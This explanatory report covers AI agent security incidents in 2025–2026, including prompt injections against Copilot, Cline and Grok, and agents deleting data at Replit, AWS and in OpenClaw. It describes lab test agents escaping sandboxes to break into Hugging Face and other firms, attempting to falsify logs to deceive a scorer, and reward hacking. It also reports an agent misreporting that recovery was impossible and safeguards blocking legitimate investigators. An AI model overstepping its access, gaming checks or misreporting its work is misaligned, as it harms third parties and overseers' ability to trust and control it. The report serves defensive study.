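Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI system. The system can access private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send data out. The third condition is easy to meet by accident, because even loading an image from a website sends a request to that site, and the requested address can contain stolen text.

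Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, met all three. It answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that the employee can read and adding relevant passages to the model's prompt. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that they called EchoLeak, later listed as CVE-2025-32711.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the email's instructions and writes an answer that includes an image, with confidential text from the documents in the image's web address. When the employee's software tries to load the image, it sends that text to the attacker.

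Microsoft had defences at three points in this sequence, and the researchers got past them all. A classifier checked for planted instructions, but the email got through because it was worded like a request to a person. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. Images could load only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request.

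Removing any one of the three conditions would have stopped the leak, but the cost to users would have been very different:

| Condition | How EchoLeak met it | What removing it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Copilot read the employee's emails and files | Copilot could not answer questions about them |
| Untrusted content | Anyone could email the employee | Copilot would ignore messages from customers and suppliers |
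| A way to send data out | Images in answers loaded automatically | Answers could not show images from outside |

This helps explain a pattern Willison noticed in more than a dozen earlier cases, including flaws in ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. Companies usually fixed the flaws by blocking the route through which data could leak. That protects the product, but not a user who connects an assistant to several tools from different makers, since one tool may read private files while another makes web requests.

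Microsoft finished its fix for EchoLeak in May 2025, and customers did not have to act. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now removes the relevant kinds of links and images from incoming content and reportedly lets companies restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. But related flaws have continued to appear. Pustozerova and colleagues list one from 2026, called ShareLeak, in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own assistants.

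Aim's researchers called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The employee did not have to click anything in the email, but did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that there was no evidence anyone had used it maliciously.

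Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their title, but Kumar and colleagues more accurately class it as demonstrated, because nobody has documented harm to a customer. Customers would have had little chance of noticing an attack, though. The attacker could use the email to tell Copilot not to mention it, and the employee might see only a broken image. The best evidence that no theft took place is therefore Microsoft's own statement, reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, that attackers did not access sensitive user data.

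### Theft and sabotage in 2026

Known attacks on AI agents are much rarer than demonstrations of such attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues found few documented cases from actual use and noted that criminals generally prefer cheaper methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. Kumar and colleagues' registry has 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of these, 75 came from one security blog, Embrace the Red, and none of the 75 involved actual harm.

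One of the better-documented attacks was on Cline, an AI coding tool. In December 2025, its maintainers began using Anthropic's model Claude to automatically sort the problem reports, called issues, that people filed on GitHub. According to Cline, any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. A stranger could therefore put instructions in an issue's title and have Claude run code. Adnan Khan found the flaw, which lasted until 9 February 2026, and described it in *Clinejection*. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an attacker copied his test before he had published it.

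The machine did not have permission to change Cline's code, but the attacker reportedly obtained publishing credentials by tampering with a cache that automated jobs share (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1680*). On 17 February, someone used a token that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. That version was available for about eight hours (SafeDep, *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*) and was downloaded about 4,000 times (LWN, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, 2026).

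Cline said that OpenClaw was not malicious and that nobody had accessed users' data. But people had received an agent with full access to their computers without their consent, and the attacker could have published malware in the same way. Cline had fixed the original flaw eight days earlier, and would probably have prevented the release if it had also revoked every exposed token then.

On 4 May 2026, an attacker used Grok to steal cryptocurrency. Bankr, a service that carries out transactions when people post commands to its bot on X, had automatically created a wallet for Grok. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Grok's X account controlled the wallet and that nobody at xAI administered it. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok reportedly translated in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as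 a command and sent the attacker three billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB, worth $150,000 to $200,000 according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, but some other details are less certain. The attacker had deleted the original message by the time CryptoSlate examined the case in *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. Bankr said it had recovered about 80 per cent of the money and that the rest was in dispute.

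Translating Morse code is normally harmless, so it would be odd to train Grok to refuse to do it. The security company Zealynx wrote that an earlier version of Bankr's bot had blocked transfers triggered by Grok's replies. Bankr's founder reportedly confirmed that the company had removed the block before launch. If so, an ordinary software rule would have prevented the theft even if Grok had posted the same reply.

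Attackers are also hiding instructions on web pages. Google searched an archive of two to three billion pages a month and found that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). The security company Forcepoint found ten hidden instructions on live sites, including one to pay $5,000 through PayPal, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reported. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests some attackers share tools. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing tools specifically for these attacks.

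These searches are good evidence of attempts, but they don't show that any agent followed the instructions. It is also hard to judge how common the attacks are from a 32 per cent rise without knowing the starting number of cases. On the other hand, Google's search left out social media, where the Grok theft took place, and a search of public pages cannot find instructions in private email.

### Better models or tighter limits

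Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all language models. David C of the NCSC thinks it may never be possible to prevent it completely. He compares a model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He says an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

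Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still claimed that prompt injection could be fixed, according to mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's commentary on Meta's rule. In 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding assistant for several kinds of subscription. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, took this as a sign that the company was very confident in the mode, though a decision about one product is not a claim to have solved the problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies to keep agents' tasks within permitted bounds, because a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. This advice is compatible with the NCSC's, whatever some OpenAI staff expect from future models.

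The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reported in July that defences trained to detect hidden orders now work well. But it also described a way round them that researchers in South Korea and the United States had demonstrated on products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The attacker falsifies a fact the agent relies on instead of giving it an order. In one test, a product review made a browser agent confuse two buttons and click "Buy Now" instead of "Read More". In another, a comment falsely appeared to come from a project's maintainer, and a coding assistant asked to apply the maintainer's fix would run the attacker's command if the programmer approved it. A model that had learned to ignore every order from a stranger could still make these mistakes, because it would be trying to do what its user had asked.

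The two approaches also limit losses differently. Suppose an assistant that can make payments obeys 1 planted instruction in 1,000, and attackers send it 2,000 emails that each ask for $5,000. On average, it will make two payments and lose $10,000. Better training that reduces the rate to 1 in 10,000 cuts the average loss to $1,000. But if an attacker then finds wording that works every time, that average no longer predicts the loss. A payment program that refuses to send more than $500 in total without a person's approval limits the loss to $500 in either case, unless the person approves a fraudulent payment.

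Meta's rule is a limit of this kind. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. A person or another reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule covers theft and sabotage as well as leaks. An email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, or by asking its user to approve each reply.

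Remoteli's bot would probably have passed Meta's rule, since it read strangers' tweets and posted replies but had no known access to anything private. Meta accepts that the rule does not prevent such minor harm. The rule is harder to apply to the Grok theft. Grok read strangers' posts and published replies, while Bankr's bot controlled the money and acted on what Grok wrote. A developer who checked only Grok might have found just two of the properties, although the two bots together had all three.

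David C recommends a simpler principle, which came from a discussion between Willison and another developer. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under it, Claude could not have run commands while reading a stranger's issue for Cline, because the stranger had no right to run them. If a stranger had prompted a reply, Bankr's bot would have given that reply no more power over the wallet than the stranger had. The principle is harder to apply to an assistant like Copilot, whose users may want it to compare a customer's email with confidential files.

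Human approval can provide some protection, but people may approve requests without reading them, and a request may not give them enough information to judge. In the test with the false button, the browser agent asked permission to click without saying which button it meant. Approval is also impractical for agents that work unattended. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could supervise them, but those systems would also have to avoid being misled.

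## Agents that damaged their own users' systems

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody has tried to mislead it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions a case that Buck Shlegeris described in 2024, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left the computer unusable.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clear out some old test data but doesn't say which data. She has given the agent her own password, which works on the customer database as well as the test one. The agent finds a table with "old" in its name and deletes it, but the table holds last year's orders. The database accepts the command because the password is valid. Nobody has broken in, so software that looks for intruders detects nothing unusual. The vague request made a mistake more likely. The mistake did serious damage because the password gave the agent too much access,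 the deletion was permanent, and nothing checked the command before it ran.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent by building an app for members of SaaStr, the community for software entrepreneurs he founded. The agent builds apps from descriptions in plain English, and according to The Stack it ran on Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin's posts on X about his progress are the main source for what went wrong, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed some of it.

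| Date in 2025 | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July | Lemkin praises Replit after building a prototype in a few hours | Lemkin |
| 17–18 July | During a code freeze, the agent deletes the production database, which holds the app's live data | Lemkin; Masad confirms the deletion |
| 18–19 July | The agent tells Lemkin that recovery is impossible, but he restores the data | Lemkin; Masad confirms that backups existed |
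| 20 July | The agent breaks another code freeze | Lemkin |
| 20 July | Masad announces separate databases for development and live data | Masad |

Some of the dates are approximate. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) give dates one day apart for the post about the recovery, perhaps because of time zones.

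According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had not realised that the agent was working on live data. At the time, Replit used the same database for development and for customers, as it acknowledged in an announcement reproduced by PulseAugur. Lemkin had imposed the freeze by sending the agent messages telling it to change nothing without permission, and SaaStr said that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

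When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run "npm run db:push" without asking. In many projects, this command makes the database's structure match the code, which can delete tables and their contents. The command contains no words such as "delete", so a safeguard that looked only for those words would have missed it.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain itself generates a plausible answer that may have little to do with why it acted. Some of Lemkin's questions were also leading. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one that asked whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". Other statements by the agent were doubtful or wrong. It claimed that it had destroyed months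 of work, although Lemkin had been using Replit for only about nine days, and that a rollback was impossible.

Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback covered database changes, and Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, explains that Replit could recreate a database from an earlier point in time. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the deletion.

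Masad confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, but the details of the freeze, its wording and the number of warnings come from Lemkin's account and screenshots. SaaStr says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register gives the same number after a complaint that the agent had created 4,000 records of fictional people. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence, so outsiders can't rule out that a later message seemed to permit the change. NDTV reported that Masad promised him a refund and a postmortem.

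Replit also introduced a planning mode that lets the agent discuss a project without changing it. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it was an enforceable freeze. Separating the databases is a stronger measure. Replit's current documentation says the agent cannot modify the production database and can read live data only through a read-only copy. When the user publishes an app, Replit flags structural changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. A careless user can still lose data at this step. For example, if the user doesn't confirm that a column was renamed, Replit drops its contents.

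### The outage at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, the Financial Times reported the following February. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro then chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change. This time it had its operator's permissions, and a human error had allowed more access than expected.

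Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false".

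The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than the argument over them suggests. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the reports also mention the excessive permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, but broad permissions are riskier with an agent because the operator may not know in advance which commands it will choose. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which addresses the permissions problem for both people and agents. Its postmortem is internal, so outsiders can't check how the approval step failed.

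### An instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the tampered version of Cline had installed, to look through her email. According to her posts, which Willison reproduced, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

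A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the summary left out her instruction. The agent began moving hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive. At 6 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

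Yue then asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied that it did and had violated it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her explanation could still be correct despite this reply, because her question had just repeated the instruction and the agent could have agreed without having kept it. The agent also said it had saved the instruction as a permanent rule. A saved rule might survive the next compaction, but the model could still fail to follow it.

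Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered most of her email. The Daily Star also mentions Chris Boyd, a software engineer who gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account. OpenClaw sent more than 500 unwanted messages, which are much harder to take back.

### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without the colleague's approval. The answer was wrong, and an engineer who followed it gave other engineers access to large amounts of company and user data they were not authorised to see. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to Futurism, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, Sev 1, but said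 that "no user data was mishandled".

Meta told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The company said a disclaimer had identified the agent as a bot, and that the exposure could have been avoided if the engineer had known better or done other checks. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry, says the agent "acted without approval". Both descriptions are partly right, since nobody had approved the agent's post, but the engineer made the change that exposed the data.

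The most important fault seems to be that the engineer was allowed to make the change alone, though Meta has not said publicly exactly what the change was. A second reviewer, or an automatic check on who was about to gain access, could have stopped it whether the bad advice came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. If the agent had shown its answer only to the colleague, that person might have spotted the mistake, but might also have passed it on. A more careful engineer might have tested the advice first, but people who ask for help often can't tell which part of the answer is wrong.

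Amazon described a similar case that month, after reports about outages on its shopping site. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, but conceded that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. It also said that none of the outages involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and CNBC found that the reference had been deleted before a meeting about the outages. The public evidence doesn't show whether the deletion corrected a mistake or spared the company embarrassment.

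Both companies emphasised human error, and both had a commercial interest in people trusting AI agents. Their explanations may still be true, but an investigation shouldn't stop at "user error", because people will sometimes follow bad advice or set a permission wrongly, and a company can limit the damage when they do.

### Which control acts at which step

An instruction in a prompt is not an access control, because the system that carries out the agent's commands never receives it. When an agent sends a database a command to delete a table, the database checks which account sent it and what that account may do. Lemkin's freeze and Yue's rule existed only in text given to the model. Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, a software vendor's guide, says, "A rule in a prompt is a request, not a lock." Such requests are still worth making because models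 usually follow them, but when a model doesn't, the extent of the damage depends on other controls.

| Control | When it acts | Where it would probably have helped | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and production systems | Before the agent starts work | Replit | Mistakes that the user later publishes |
| Narrow credentials | When the agent sends a command | AWS and OpenClaw | Bad advice that a person follows |
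| Approval for irreversible acts | Just before a command runs | Replit and AWS | Requests that people approve without reading |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | After the damage | Replit, where a rollback worked | Leaks, sent messages and time offline |

Yue's agent only needed to read her email to suggest what to delete. If she had given it read-only access, the mail service would have blocked every attempt to trash a message, regardless of what compaction did to her instruction. But she would then have had to delete the emails herself or grant wider access later, and many people use an agent to avoid such work.

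Narrow credentials for the agent would not have prevented the exposure at Meta, because the engineer acted on the agent's output with their own permissions. The agent "just needed a human to trust its output", Nik Kairinos, head of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro. The engineer's permissions needed to be limited, or their use needed a second check.

Backups protect data only if the agent's credentials cannot delete them. An agent whose account controls both the database and its backups can destroy both. Somebody also needs to practise restoring the data without relying on the agent, because the agent can be wrong about whether a restore is possible, as it was in Lemkin's case.

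Asking the user for approval can prevent damage before it happens, but it becomes less reliable as requests multiply. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. If each request takes 15 seconds to check, the user spends 50 minutes a day checking and sees a dangerous request about once every five days. After hundreds of harmless requests, many people will start clicking "yes" without reading. If the agent asks only before irreversible acts, and there are two of these a day, the user sees ten requests in five days, including the dangerous one. Checking then takes 30 seconds a day, and about one request in ten is dangerous.

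These numbers are invented, and incident records offer little to replace them with. Kumar and colleagues found only two records of real-world attacks or accidents involving a generative agent that needed approval for its actions, which is too few to judge how well approval works.

It can also be hard to tell which acts are irreversible. The command that Lemkin's agent reported running might have looked routine to a person who saw only its name. A more useful approval request would state the effect, for example that the command will remove two tables containing 2,400 records. The software would have to work out what a command would change before running it, which is easier for a database than for an agent that can run any program on a computer.

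## AI laboratories' agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies found that agents in their security tests had entered other organisations' systems. The companies had asked the agents to break into practice targets, but nobody had told them to touch real organisations. These failures therefore involved no attacker, although the victims suffered the same unauthorised access as in an ordinary hack.

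AI companies test how well a new model can hack before they release it, to decide which safeguards it needs. They normally run the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. They also switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the model can do, which leaves the sandbox to provide most of the protection for everyone outside.

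### The test behind the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must write a program that exploits it. The agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag.

Some of the tasks may be impossible, because not every weakness can be exploited. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of them. These tasks make up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

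OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they could all fetch software packages from the same internal server, and some began using it to leave messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

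OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most of them apparently never used the board. But communication between agents can make a rare event common. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of the sandbox. On average two agents will find a way out, and there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one will. If those two can post what they found, every agent that reads the post may get out too, instead of only two.

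Two models were involved. OpenAI also sold one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers, but in this incident it ran with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

### What the agents reached

The agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package server's software. They then found access credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get further into the company's systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also gained administrator access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

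The damage to customers seems to have been small. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. This comes from the company's technical timeline, whose summary the security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents proposed a change to its private code, but it never entered a released version. If it had, the harm could have spread to people who download from the site.

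The agents also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and launched much of the attack from there. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. The agents stored files in an account belonging to a user of another service, which OpenAI does not name.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. This slowed the investigation, and the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that they could run on their own computers. OpenAI had turned off its own safeguards of this general kind for the test.

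### When it happened

Accounts give different dates for the attack because they refer to different events. Fortune (2026) dates the start to 9 July, when the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction took place. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The dates are compatible, as the blogger Dubach also points out, because the earliest actions took place on other people's computers.

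| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start the main message board |
| 9 July | Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack begins |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents obtain data from a production server at 04:38 and run their first command on one at 16:07 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
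| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The intrusion is therefore best dated to 11–13 July, and the events that led to it to 8 July onwards. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It found out because they had moved on to attacking its research systems.

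### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face inferred that the agents had tried to cheat by stealing the solutions to the test. OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly sought information about the program that scored their answers.

By then the agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's scorer did not check how a flag had been obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. The break-in was largely an attempt to get round this supposed check, and the agents searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might show how to deceive the scorer.

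Hugging Face could see what the agents had done, but Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of why they had done it, because they could also read the chain of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem) in about 1,300 transcripts. The agents wrote this text before they acted, so it is more informative than the explanation Replit's agent gave when Lemkin questioned it afterwards, though a model's written reasoning may still leave out part of what determines its behaviour.

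The three investigators report that they spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the full extent of the damage.

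The transcripts may not be completely reliable. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions so that the scorer would accept their flags. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all apparently small tests, and could not rule out that they had missed better-hidden ones. OpenAI says no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may be describing different logs. Future investigators will need a record that the agents cannot alter, because a transcript is the best evidence of why an agent acted.

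Many agents joined in to help the other agents' research into cheating, although their reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, had increased over the training runs behind the research model.

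Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the message board. Persistence helps an agent finish a difficult task, but if the task is impossible, it mostly gives the agent more time to try things it shouldn't.

After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. That would be a large improvement from a simple precaution, though OpenAI ran the tests itself. The precaution would not be enough alone. If 1 per cent of 700 agents attacked outside systems, that would be seven agents, and one agent can use a message board to share its discoveries with the rest.

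### Three warnings before July's attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's report gives the details.

In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using a message board and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 26 May, agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but both involved the same kind of behaviour towards the same company.

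On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' activity overloaded the server late on 4 July, and it stopped working. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, built a new one with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Within a day agents had reached the internet again, and they soon had a new message board.

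OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. It also says that the monitoring system it has since introduced, which reads agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tuned its methods knowing what to look for. In June the tool did give a warning, and staff correctly identified its source but decided to let the test continue.

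### Anthropic's tests and an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs, and it found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three victims without naming them.

The cause at Anthropic was simpler than at OpenAI. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Claude's task was to find a flag by breaking into a fictional company's computers. When it found real computers instead, it generally treated them as part of the exercise.

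In the most serious case, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning but continued the attack.

In another case, a test document contained a fictional company's setup instructions for new employees, which required a Python package that didn't exist. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI. Slopsquatters do the same with package names that models invent by mistake. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further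 into its systems.

Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. When scanners began installing the package, the model assumed they were actors in the exercise. Anthropic says that the lengths Claude went to to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whether or not it believed it was in a simulation.

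In the third case, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later stopped after concluding that the system was real.

Anthropic notes that this was its newest model and that the result may indicate that more advanced models respond better, but it warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The tasks and the evidence available to the models also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the newest model would have stopped in the other two situations.

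Meta and Google also traced cases of their own to misconfigured tests that were still connected to the internet. A company can prevent such failures by checking that the test machine can't reach an outside address before starting an agent on it, and by blocking outgoing traffic separately from the sandbox. It can also tell the agent which systems are in scope, as Anthropic now suggests.

Those checks would have helped less at OpenAI, where the agents had no direct connection and reached the internet through a service they were allowed to use. OpenAI needed to treat every shared service as a possible way out. It also needed to consider what agents would do after it closed one route, since fixing the server in early July stopped them for only a couple of days.

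### When the victims heard

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion into its systems. Anthropic had reached two of its three victims by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything. An organisation that misses an intrusion depends on the AI company to tell it, so it stays unaware until the company discovers what its agent did and decides to inform it.

| Case | Access | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim |
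|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still out of reach on 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | Accounts conflict | 10 September |

In June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Notice followed on 10 September, 72 to 101 days later. Accounts conflict on when OpenAI learned of the access, so it is hard to say what went wrong. The main problem was poor monitoring if the company learned of it only shortly before 10 September, or its decision to wait if it had known for weeks.

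The earliest victim in Anthropic's cases waited about three months or more for notice, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic looked at the records. Anthropic sent notices within three days of finding the cases. A useful disclosure gives the dates of access, discovery and notice, because a company that published only the date of its notice could hide a delay in discovering the access or in notifying the victim.

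OpenAI said in early October that it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. It may have many more to inform, because it was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and had said the review would take months. The Hugging Face intrusion remained the most severe case it had found.

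TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) explains that the figure counts organisations that had received a notice by 26 September. It is not a count of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI said that in some cases models had used internet access in unintended ways, which could mean anything from sending a website an unwelcome request to using somebody's password. The total could rise as the search continues.

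India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, issued a public advisory on 15 October. A public warning can reach organisations that a company has not identified and so cannot notify individually.

### Security incident or misaligned behaviour?

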